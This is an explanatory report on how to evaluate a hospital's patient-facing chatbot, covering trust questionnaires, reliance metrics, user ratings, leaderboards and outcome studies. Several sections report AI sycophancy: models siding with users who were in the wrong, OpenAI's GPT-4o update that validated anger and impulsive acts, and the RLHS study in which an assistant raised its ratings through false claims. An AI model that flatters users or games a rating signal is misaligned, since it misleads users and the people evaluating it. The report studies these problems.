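Separate scores are safer for the hospital because it can always combine them later. Suppose a new patient gives the chatbot 2 for trust and 2 for distrust because he hardly knows it. An experienced patient gives it 5 for trust and 6.2 for distrust because she uses it every day but checks everything it says about drugs. Both patients have a combined score of 3.7 after the negative items are reversed, but the first may need an introduction to the chatbot, while the second may already be using it sensibly.

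McGrath and colleagues also produced a version with only three statements, about confidence, reliability and trust, which the hospital could use after every conversation. None of the three mentions honesty or fairness, but scores still fell when a scenario gave the assistant less integrity. The short version is therefore useful for detecting a problem, but a developer won't know from a lower score what went wrong.

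### Four kinds of trust in two countries

Newer scales include feelings that people rarely have about an autopilot. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, collected 63 items from older questionnaires and added nine after interviews and focus groups. They surveyed 1,546 people in China and the United States and used the answers to cut the list to 22 items. A second survey, with 1,426 people, tested the result. The items of this Human-AI Trust Scale form four factors:

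- affective trust, with items such as "AI is my close friend"
- competence trust, with items such as "The AI is reliable"
- benevolence and integrity, which includes whether people could confide in the AI
- perceived risk, with items such as "The AI is deceptive"

The four-factor model fitted well, with a CFI of 0.956 and an RMSEA of 0.055. Sun and colleagues treat perceived risk as a form of distrust and report that some users combine it with high trust. Only 3.7 per cent of the second sample, or about 53 people, did so.

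Other teams have found different factors. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) started with 14 items and ended with instrumental, relational and transparency-grounded trust. The researchers dropped the items on benevolence and integrity because they mostly grouped with those on competence. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) compared two- and three-factor versions of another scale, which fit about equally well (CFIs of 0.955 and 0.957). The researchers chose two factors because benevolence and integrity were almost indistinguishable, with a correlation of 0.966. The number of factors depends on which items researchers include and whom they ask, so factor analysis alone cannot establish how many kinds of trust there are.

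The hospital should also consider which kinds of trust it wants patients to have. High competence trust is welcome if the chatbot is competent. A high score for affective trust could mean that patients agree with the statement "My needs and desires are very important to AI", and the hospital might not want them to believe that.

### When can two groups' averages be compared?

To compare trust in a chatbot at a Chinese and an American hospital, a certifier must establish measurement invariance, which researchers usually check in stages.

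They first check that the same items form the same factors in both groups, which is called configural invariance. Metric invariance also requires that a given rise in trust raises the answer to an item by the same amount in both countries. The certifier could then compare changes, such as whether a redesign raised trust more in one hospital than in the other. To compare average trust, the certifier needs scalar invariance, which also requires equal baselines, so that people with equal trust give the same answers on average in both countries.

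A translation can easily shift the baselines. If three of the six competence items sound milder in Chinese, and Chinese patients rate each one point higher, their average will be half a point higher even if their trust is no different.

At each stage, researchers force more of the model to be equal across groups and check whether it fits worse. Sun and colleagues accepted a stage if the CFI fell by no more than 0.010. Their scale passed every stage for women and men. Across the two countries, it passed the configural and metric stages, but some items had different baselines. They let those baselines vary and kept the rest equal, which is called partial invariance. They nevertheless conclude, without this qualification, that the scale is invariant across cultural groups.

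With partial invariance, a researcher can still compare average trust, but only by using a statistical model that allows for the faulty items, not by adding up the answers. Sun and colleagues report that Americans were less likely than Chinese users to be in the group with the highest trust and low perceived risk. Some of that gap may come from the baselines, and some from the samples, since the Americans in the second survey were about ten years older on average. The certifier would do better to compare each hospital with its own earlier scores.

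### What people do with advice

Measures of reliance avoid the problem of wording because they record decisions. The simplest is the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. Another is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. For numerical answers, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves towards the AI's figure. If Maria thinks she should wait four hours between doses, the chatbot tells her eight and she settles on seven, she has moved three quarters of the way.

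None of the three measures distinguishes good advice from bad. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) separates the two by having people answer a question alone, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. Four outcomes are informative.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
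| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where a person's first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can then tell whose judgement the person relied on. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that about ten include these cases. Under this broader definition, a patient who was wrong from the start and received the same wrong advice counts as over-reliant. The narrower definition is better for a hospital that wants to know whether its chatbot misled a patient.

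Two ratios summarize the table. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps their first answer when it was right and the AI's advice was wrong.

Suppose the hospital tests patients on questions about medicines that its pharmacists have already answered. In 40 cases the patient is wrong at first and the chatbot is right, and the patient switches to the chatbot's answer in 30 of them. Relative AI reliance is 30/40, or 0.75, and the other 10 cases count as under-reliance. In another 20 cases the patient is right at first and the chatbot is wrong, and the patient keeps their own answer in 8. Relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 0.40, and the other 12 cases count as over-reliance.

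These patients are right in 38 of the 60 cases, but they would have been right in 40 if they had always followed the chatbot's advice. If only accuracy mattered, the hospital should encourage patients to always follow it, which would reduce their self-reliance to zero. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the wrong advice could do.

The two ratios also show whether patients can tell good advice from bad. Someone who switched to the system's advice in 70 per cent of disagreements, regardless of whether it was right, would score about 0.70 and 0.30, which add up to 1. The patients' ratios add up to 1.15, which is only slightly better. If the hospital put a warning on every answer and the ratios became 0.60 and 0.55, the sum would still be 1.15, so patients would be more cautious but no better at spotting errors. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Trust,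 distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that lowering trust reduces reliance on good advice as well as bad, whereas people need to recognize specific reasons not to rely on a system.

### Do trust scores predict reliance?

Schemmer and colleagues measured both trust and reliance in an experiment in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that the AI was right about half of them. Half the participants saw only the AI's prediction, and the others also saw the words that had influenced it.

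| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6 per cent | 38.9 per cent |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9 per cent | 69.5 per cent |
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The explanations made people more willing to accept good advice, though the statistical evidence was borderline (p = 0.05). Their trust scores hardly changed, so a developer who used only the questionnaire would have concluded that the explanations had no effect.

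Participants in the first group accepted right advice in 29.6 per cent of the relevant cases and wrong advice in 28.1 per cent, which suggests that they tended to reject advice whether or not it was right. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the group's high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. The explanations widened the gap between the two acceptance rates from 1.5 percentage points to 8.3.

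Other explanations have improved one ratio and worsened the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with those that only listed features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points overall, but not because people caught more errors. They overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them.

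People's own reports only partly predict their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people reported relying on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so one measure accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in the other. In the scenario studies by McGrath and colleagues, models that included trust scores explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in people's intention to use a system. But participants stated their intentions on the same kind of form, minutes after rating their trust, and the team did not observe their actual behaviour.

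The questionnaire can still be valid if trust is only weakly linked to behaviour, since people sometimes follow advice they distrust. But the weak link means the hospital can't use trust scores instead of observing reliance. Raees and Papangelis likewise conclude from their review that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

Reliance tests also have limits. Of the 22 studies in that review, 20 used novices and seven used simulated AI systems. Most studies of reliance cover single decisions with fixed answers, while a chatbot may give good and bad advice in the same paragraph. The method also requires people to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which may make them more careful. Patients rarely do this before they ask a question. Samples of the important cases are often small. With 8 successes in 20 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for relative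 self-reliance runs from about 0.2 to 0.6.

### From a trust score to evidence about the system

On its own, a trust score describes the people who filled in the questionnaire, and a chatbot can raise it by flattering them or by giving better advice. To learn about the chatbot, the hospital has to compare the score with how well the chatbot performs.

It can do this without putting trust and trustworthiness on a common scale. Suppose pharmacists find that the chatbot answers 97 per cent of questions about vitamins correctly but only 80 per cent of questions about drug interactions. If the same patients rate their trust at 5.4 for vitamins and 5.5 for interactions, their trust is no lower where the chatbot is worse and the possible harm is greater. Something in the way the chatbot presents its answers probably hides the difference, though the hospital still doesn't know what the right level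 of trust would be. The hospital can make the same comparison between versions of the chatbot. If accuracy on interactions rises to 92 per cent and trust stays the same, patients may not have noticed the improvement, or they may have trusted the old version too much.

The reliance test can then show whether this misplaced trust leads to mistakes. If patients stick to their own answer in only 8 of 20 cases where the chatbot gives wrong advice about interactions, the hospital has good reason to send those questions to a pharmacist, however much patients say they trust the chatbot. Neither ratio can be calculated for a question such as whether Maria should put up with a drug's side effects, because there is no answer key. The hospital can still ask whether she trusts the chatbot with that decision, but it will need other evidence to judge whether she should trust it.

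## Do user ratings and benchmark scores predict how people fare?

The most direct evidence is what happens to patients after they use the chatbot. The hospital would rather not wait for that evidence, and it already has patients' ratings of their conversations and the chatbot's score of 94 per cent on the medical test. Either would be a good substitute if it predicted later events, such as whether patients take their medicines safely or come to hospital when they need to. Researchers have compared ratings and test scores with what people go on to believe, decide and do, and the results are discouraging for anyone hoping to rely on either measure alone.

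### Ratings of an assistant that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is a hard test for user ratings because the same reply can please people and mislead them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often 11 language models available in 2025 were sycophantic. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the writer had done or planned to do 48 per cent more often than human advisers did. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases.

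The technology news site The Decoder describes one exchange from the study, in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. One of the two also varied the tone of the reply, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants chatted for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o about a real quarrel of their own, and it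 either defended or criticised their behaviour. Afterwards, everyone answered questions on seven-point scales, except for trust, which they rated from 0 to 7.

| Difference, in points, when the reply took the person's side | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, supposed author varied (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
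| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust (belief in its capability) | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust (belief in its integrity) | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to consult it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people rated the flattering assistant 9 per cent higher for quality than the critical one. They also trusted its performance 8 per cent more and its integrity 9 per cent more. It scored higher on the questionnaire items about honesty and good character, which the hospital might have hoped to use to detect flattery. Some participants called the flattering assistant objective or fair.

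Most of these outcomes are attitudes and intentions. The closest measure of behaviour was a letter that participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel but did not have to send. Participants apologised or admitted fault in 75 per cent of the letters written after critical replies, compared with 50 per cent of those written after flattering replies.

Participants also rated the reply higher and trusted it more when they believed a person had written it than when they believed an AI had. But the supposed author made no significant difference to how far the reply changed their view of the quarrel. A patient who gives the chatbot a mediocre rating may therefore be following it as closely as one who rates it highly.

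The size of the effect on ratings is harder to interpret, because the experiments compared two extremes. In the live chat, one assistant was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was told to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper that includes two of the experiments). Nobody tested an even-handed assistant, partly because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. The 9 per cent is therefore the difference in ratings between flattery and condemnation, and users might have rated an even-handed reply above both. Nobody had independently judged who was at fault in the live chat either, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right.

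The imagined quarrels are better evidence of harm because the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong in every one. In these quarrels, the replies that moved people further from the forum's verdict also got higher ratings. A hospital that chooses between two chatbots by their user ratings could therefore end up with the one that tells patients they were right to skip a dose.

### How OpenAI released a model that its users liked

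OpenAI had to make a decision of this kind in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. An update to GPT-4o, which reached all users by 25 April, had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

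The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked fine. So did its A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version and the company compared their ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, a practice it calls "vibe checks", and some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI had to weigh the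 good results against the testers' vague concerns, and it launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

The problem became clear after two days of ordinary use. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new versions early and give direct feedback.

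This is a company's account of its own mistake in a single case, and it gives no figures for the A/B test or for how many testers objected. Testers probably also feel uneasy about some models that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI doesn't report how often this happens, so outsiders can't tell how well testers' unease predicts trouble. User feedback also helped reveal the fault after the launch, so the episode is not clear evidence that experts judge models better than users do. If a nurse finds a new version "a bit off", it would be sensible for the hospital to read that version's conversations and work out what she noticed, which might then become a line in a rubric.

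### What happens when a rating becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people try to use it to control something. This is Goodhart's law, better known in the shorter form "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Suppose patients' rating of a chatbot is the average of its usefulness and its agreeableness, each scored out of 10. The current version scores 6 for usefulness and 5 for agreeableness, so its rating is 5.5. As long as no vendor is trying to raise the rating, agreeableness varies more or less by accident, and more useful chatbots tend to be rated higher. A vendor that starts training for the rating will raise whichever score is easier to raise. If agreeing with patients is easier to train than medical competence, the next version might score 4 for usefulness and 9 for agreeableness.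 Its rating would rise to 6.5, although patients would be worse off.

OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then included such ratings among the results it looked at in the A/B test. A check that uses the same signal as the training is unlikely to reveal that the signal is faulty. This is also a reason to take seriously Sharma and colleagues' finding that potentially disempowering conversations with Claude had higher thumbs-up rates, whatever the cause.

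Public leaderboards make the pressure stronger, because a high position attracts customers and press. On the best-known, Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators convert the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model *i* a strength πᵢ and assumes that:

P(*i* beats *j*) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

On the leaderboard's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of votes, excluding ties, and a 10-point lead means winning about 51 per cent.

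Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions on the leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. Cohere began the study after its own model appeared in fewer contests than it expected.

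A company that picks the best of many scores benefits from luck as well as merit. To isolate the luck, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this gap is well within chance, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But if a company entered 27 identical copies with that margin of error, the highest score would be about 20 points above the model's true level on average.

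The operators estimate a bonus of only about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and they say it fades as new users vote on the published model. They reject the claim that private testing can add 100 points, because that figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of scores. That criticism is fair, and the paper also gives inconsistent results, about 100 points from 10 private versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena has since proposed to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in.

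New votes correct for luck, but they don't help if the versions really differ and voters prefer the wrong one. In that case the most agreeable version wins its private tests and keeps winning after release. The Decoder reports that the operators consider it a good thing if testing helps companies match the preferences of millions of people. That is true only if people vote for what serves them well, and the experiments on sycophancy give reason to doubt that they do.

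Meta's Llama 4 entry on the leaderboard was a version customised to please human voters, according to an LMArena statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that it would add the publicly available version. Until then, anyone who chose Llama 4 for its ranking would have downloaded a different model from the one people had voted for.

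Singh and colleagues also trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, with 0, 30 or 70 per cent of it taken from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. They then tested the copies on 500 difficult Arena prompts, with an LLM judge in place of voters. As the share of Arena data increased, the win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5 to 42.7 and then 49.9 per cent. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not improve and were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent.

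LMArena objects that the experiment shows little about the leaderboard itself because an LLM, not the public, judged the answers. The result also calls for caution because practice in answering people's questions would not be expected to improve a model's score on a multiple-choice exam. The models may have learned to write better answers, or only answers that the judge liked.

Even if nobody gamed a leaderboard, its choice of questions would be a problem for a hospital. Singh and colleagues mention a sample of 33,000 Arena prompts that had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. People who enjoy testing chatbots choose the questions and the winning answers, and other groups can prefer different answers. The testers' votes are weak evidence about what would help a patient who has just gone home with a blood thinner.

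### When the model knows the answer and its user doesn't find it

The vendor's test score has a different weakness. Flattery can't raise a chatbot's score on questions with agreed answers, but a chatbot that answers well-written questions correctly can still be little help to someone who doesn't know what to ask. The clearest evidence is a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public, first released as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Its lead author, Andrew Bean, also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

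The study tested GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+ on medical scenarios. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), the models identified the relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of scenarios when tested alone. Participants who used the same models identified it in less than 34.5 per cent, no better than a control group that received no AI. The models had often mentioned the right condition during the conversation, but they failed to get a missing detail from the participant, or the participant's final decision did not include the condition.

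The fall from 95 per cent to 34 shows that the benchmark overstated what people would achieve with a model. The comparison with the control group matters more to a hospital, because people using a model were no better than the control group at identifying the condition. Testing with simulated patients did not solve the problem, since the simulations did not predict the failures of the real participants. A language model playing a patient may mention a symptom that a real person would forget, or read a long answer to the end. This affects the hospital's plans, because simulated patients were the obvious way to test a chatbot that had no users yet.

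These models are old by now, and newer ones may be better at asking questions. But the older models' failures didn't come from a lack of knowledge, so a higher score on a medical exam would not show that the gap has closed. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that benchmarks start too late, with a case that somebody has already put into words, while real patients are vague, play down their symptoms or misunderstand them. The paper tests more recent models, chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on this earlier stage. It examines whether a model asks the key questions first, corrects a patient's unsafe plan, judges urgency sensibly when the facts are uncertain, and leaves a summary that a clinician can use. The hospital could put all four in a rubric, since each is observable in a transcript, but it would still need to test the chatbots with patients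 to find out whether the better-scoring one leads to better decisions.

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that advise patients on how soon to seek care, cites a poll in which 32 per cent of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41 per cent said that a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a professional. The paper gives the example of a user who writes only "I feel dizzy." The chatbot replies with self-care advice, emergency warnings and, at the end, the question it should have asked first. Everything in the reply is medically relevant, so a marker checking it against a list of facts might give it full marks, even though a dizzy user may stop reading before reaching the question.

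Human ratings and technical scores can also conflict for the same conversation. *MentalHospital* (2026) had 12 language models, 14 medical trainees and 8 experts conduct consultations in a virtual psychiatric clinic. The experts beat the strongest specialist medical model by an average of 37 percentage points across five objective measures of clinical competence. But the best language models scored higher than the experts on expressed empathy (2.16 to 1.22) and apparent diagnostic rigour (3.14 to 2.54). A buyer's choice between a model and a clinician would therefore depend on whether they went by empathy or objective competence. Because the clinic is virtual, neither score can be used to tell which patients would recover.

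A test's format can matter as much as its content. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that an evaluation's format partly determines how often a consumer health chatbot appears to misjudge urgency. The hospital should therefore ask the vendor whether the chatbot chose from a list in the test that produced the 94 per cent, whether it could ask questions, and who wrote the cases.

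### Good advice, faithfully followed

A chatbot could pass all these tests and persuade its users to act without leaving them any better off. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK's AI Security Institute that followed people long enough to check. The 2,302 participants were representative of the British population. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent reported what they had done and how they felt.

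The team had trained a smaller model on experts' judgements to intercept harmful replies, and a later review found that only 0.09 per cent of GPT-4o's messages had been potentially harmful. Of the participants who had discussed a problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, including 62 per cent of those who rated their problem as very severe. Yet the conversations about problems lowered well-being for a short time, and after two to three weeks these participants were doing no better than those who had chatted about hobbies.

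Some of the 75.6 per cent probably just said yes when asked whether they had followed the advice. In the control group, 59.5 per cent also reported following advice, so the conversations about problems raised the figure by only 16 percentage points. General well-being is also a broad measure that can miss the benefits of good advice. Someone who finally books a blood test on a chatbot's advice may have done the right thing and feel no happier three weeks later. The intervention was also small, a single 20-minute conversation.

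Still, the trial distinguishes between safe advice, advice that people follow, and advice that improves their lives, which a vendor might present as the same thing. Evidence for the first two did not guarantee the third. Giving GPT-4o personal details about participants raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent, and participants who received personalised advice also reported higher well-being than those who did not. So following the advice and feeling better can occur together in one comparison but not in another, and the hospital has to measure both.

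### A plan for testing AI in use

Outcome studies are expensive because they need many patients. Suppose 10 per cent of a hospital's patients normally return as emergencies within a month, and the hospital hopes the chatbot will reduce this to 7 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, it would need about 1,350 patients with the chatbot and 1,350 without it. Few hospitals can run a study this large for every product, and none can repeat it for every update.

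Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, propose sharing the work of evaluating AI through the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), a coalition of researchers, companies and public bodies anchored at Virginia State University. They compare most current evaluation to a controlled clinical trial of a drug, and say that AI also needs something like the monitoring of side effects after a drug goes on sale.

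FRAME is developing two things. In its testing sandbox, thousands of paid or volunteer panel members would carry out realistic tasks online with commercial AI systems and report what happened, including when they ignored an answer, worked around it or gave up. Software would run the same tasks through scripted conversations with no people involved, and both human reviewers and an LLM judge would classify the results with the same rubrics. Its metrics hub would then turn the records into indicators of six kinds:

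- how much people use a system, and for what
- how they work with it, including rework and over-reliance
- how well it serves different groups, such as people who use assistive technology
- early signs of harm in routine use
- value to the organisation, such as faster decisions or fewer complaints
- long-term effects on culture and society

Running real and simulated users side by side is the most promising part of the plan because it would show on which tasks the two behave alike. The hospital needs to know this before it relies on simulated patients. The plan also asks panel members to report what they did rather than rate the system. A patient's report that she rang the ward because she couldn't understand the chatbot is more useful than a rating of three stars out of five.

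The term "real-world" overstates what FRAME would measure, however, because its indicators would come from tasks in the sandbox. For dangerous subjects, FRAME would use harmless substitutes to protect the participants. Someone who acts out a question about blood thinners has no reason to be frightened, and frightened people may read differently. The white paper sets out methods and intentions, and its main example, about which decisions a transport company could automate, is hypothetical. Researchers would still have to show that FRAME's indicators predict what happens in organisations, as with any other soft metric.

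### The case for asking users anyway

Ratings cost almost nothing to collect, and a chatbot's million users can rate conversations on subjects that no test designer thought of. OpenAI still finds ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. This suggests that a cluster of bad ratings is a good reason to read the conversations, even though a high average doesn't justify approving the product.

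There is also a moral argument for listening to patients, because if the hospital ignores what they say about the chatbot, somebody else has to decide what is good for them. Cheng and colleagues relied on a Reddit forum to decide who was in the wrong, and they acknowledge that its verdicts may reflect the norms of a particular population. They also treat making amends as desirable, but some people are right not to apologise. A patient who prefers a reassuring chatbot may know that she copes badly with lists of risks. People also don't accept whatever an assistant tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants adopted an AI system's moral advice less often when it came with bad reasons.

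The argument is strongest when people know what they are judging. Immediately after a conversation, Maria can say whether she understood the chatbot and whether it was rude, but she can only guess whether its advice was good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of rating an assistant after the outcome is known. They trained two versions of a small language model to advise shoppers, using feedback from a larger model that played the customer. For one version, the larger model gave feedback right after the conversation. For the other, it first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase, such as whether a television had the required 8K resolution.

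Two hundred people then each used one of the two versions to choose a product. They rated that version after deciding, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on verdicts after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the shopper, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
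| Share who regretted the purchase | 64 per cent | 23 per cent |

Before the outcome, the two versions had almost the same rating, although one was losing people money. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with actual benefit except for the version trained on them, as Goodhart's law would predict. Those ratings were therefore informative, but lost their value when training taught the assistant to raise them by making false claims.

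Shopping suits this method unusually well because a television's resolution is a matter of fact and the experimenters told buyers the truth at once. Patients can often judge in the same way whether a chatbot's instructions for changing a dressing worked. But a patient may never find out that a bleed could have been avoided, and someone who refuses to apologise to a friend may never learn how the friend would have responded to an apology. The experiment also used small models from 2024.

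Delayed ratings are also incomplete, because some people don't reply. Suppose the hospital writes to 200 patients after a month, and the chatbot's advice had gone badly for 40 of them. If 60 per cent of the satisfied patients reply but only 30 per cent of the others, because some are ill again or have lost patience with the hospital, it will receive 96 good reports and 12 bad ones. The failure rate will appear to be 11 per cent when it is 20. The hospital could telephone a random sample of those who didn't reply and check the ward's records for the rest. That would take a few days' work, and the hospital would probably learn more from it than from another thousand ratings collected at the end of a chat.

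## Whose judgements and expectations should count?

Telephoning patients who ignored a survey would still leave out everyone who never used the chatbot, including people its mistakes affect. Maria's daughter will have to drive her to the hospital if the chatbot misses a bleed, and the ward nurses will take calls from patients it confuses. ISO chose the term "human-centred" partly to include such people, but most studies of trust and user ratings ask only users, or people playing the part of users, so the hospital has to decide for itself whom to ask and about what.

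### What each group can and cannot see

| Group | In the hospital | Can judge | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct users | Patients who talk to the chatbot | Whether they understood it, felt pressed and could act on its advice | Whether a plausible answer was wrong |
| Affected people who never use it | Relatives, ward nurses, patients stuck in a longer emergency queue | The work, worry and delay that it causes them | The conversation, and often the fact that a chatbot was involved |
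| Domain experts | Pharmacists, doctors | Whether the advice is correct and complete | How it reads to a frightened person at home, and what that person values |
| The public | Taxpayers and future patients | What a public hospital may do in their name, and who should bear the risks | How the chatbot works in daily use |

Users can miss errors even in simple tasks. In *An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria* (Mitts, 2025), people answered questions about short videos and then saw an AI system's answers. They often assumed that its wrong answers were right, even though they had just watched the videos, and some doubted themselves when they disagreed with it. A patient reading an answer about a drug interaction has much less to check it against.

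Experts are better at spotting such errors, but that gives them no special authority over values. A pharmacist can tell Maria how much stopping a drug would raise her risk of a stroke, but not whether a year with fewer side effects is worth that risk to her.

People who are affected by the chatbot but don't use it are the hardest to reach, because they leave no ratings. The hospital would have to seek them out, for instance by recording why people ring the ward and by asking patients who else helped them act on its advice.

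### A leaderboard with recruited raters

Chatbot Arena counts votes from anyone who chooses to vote, while the company Prolific recruits raters for its HUMAINE leaderboard. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports on 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom who compared 28 language models. The researchers filled 22 demographic strata: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK.

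Participants chose their own subject and held a conversation of at least three turns. Each message went to two unnamed models at once. Sending both models the same messages keeps the comparison fair in one way, but it may hide differences in how well they draw out information, a skill that matters to a hospital. If only one model responds with a question about a patient's symptoms, the other still receives the answer.

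Participants then picked the better model, or declared a tie, on five dimensions:

- core task performance and reasoning
- communication style and presentation
- interaction fluidity and adaptiveness
- trust, ethics and safety
- overall winner

The first four came from a pilot in which 514 Americans rated conversations on 30 qualities. Many of these ratings were so closely correlated that the team merged them. The estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was slightly above 1, which is impossible for a real correlation and suggests that people did not distinguish between the two.

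The Bradley-Terry model behind Chatbot Arena's scores, in its basic form, has no place for ties. HUMAINE uses an extension that does. For models A and B:

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

P(B wins) = e^−η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

Here η is A's advantage over B for a particular rater. It combines the difference in the models' general strength with adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The other parameter, ν, describes how readily raters declare a tie, and each of the five dimensions has its own ν.

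Two equal models have η = 0, so they tie with probability ν/(2 + ν). A tie rate of 10 per cent would imply a ν of about 0.22, and 65 per cent would imply about 3.7. If model A is better, with η = 0.5, it wins 67 per cent of comparisons, ties 9 per cent and loses 24 per cent at the lower ν. At the higher ν, it wins 28 per cent, ties 62 per cent and loses 10 per cent. A wins about 2.7 times for every loss in both cases, but because HUMAINE counts a tie as half a win, A's expected score falls from 0.71 to 0.59. Where ties are common, scores are closer together and the ranking depends on a minority of the votes.

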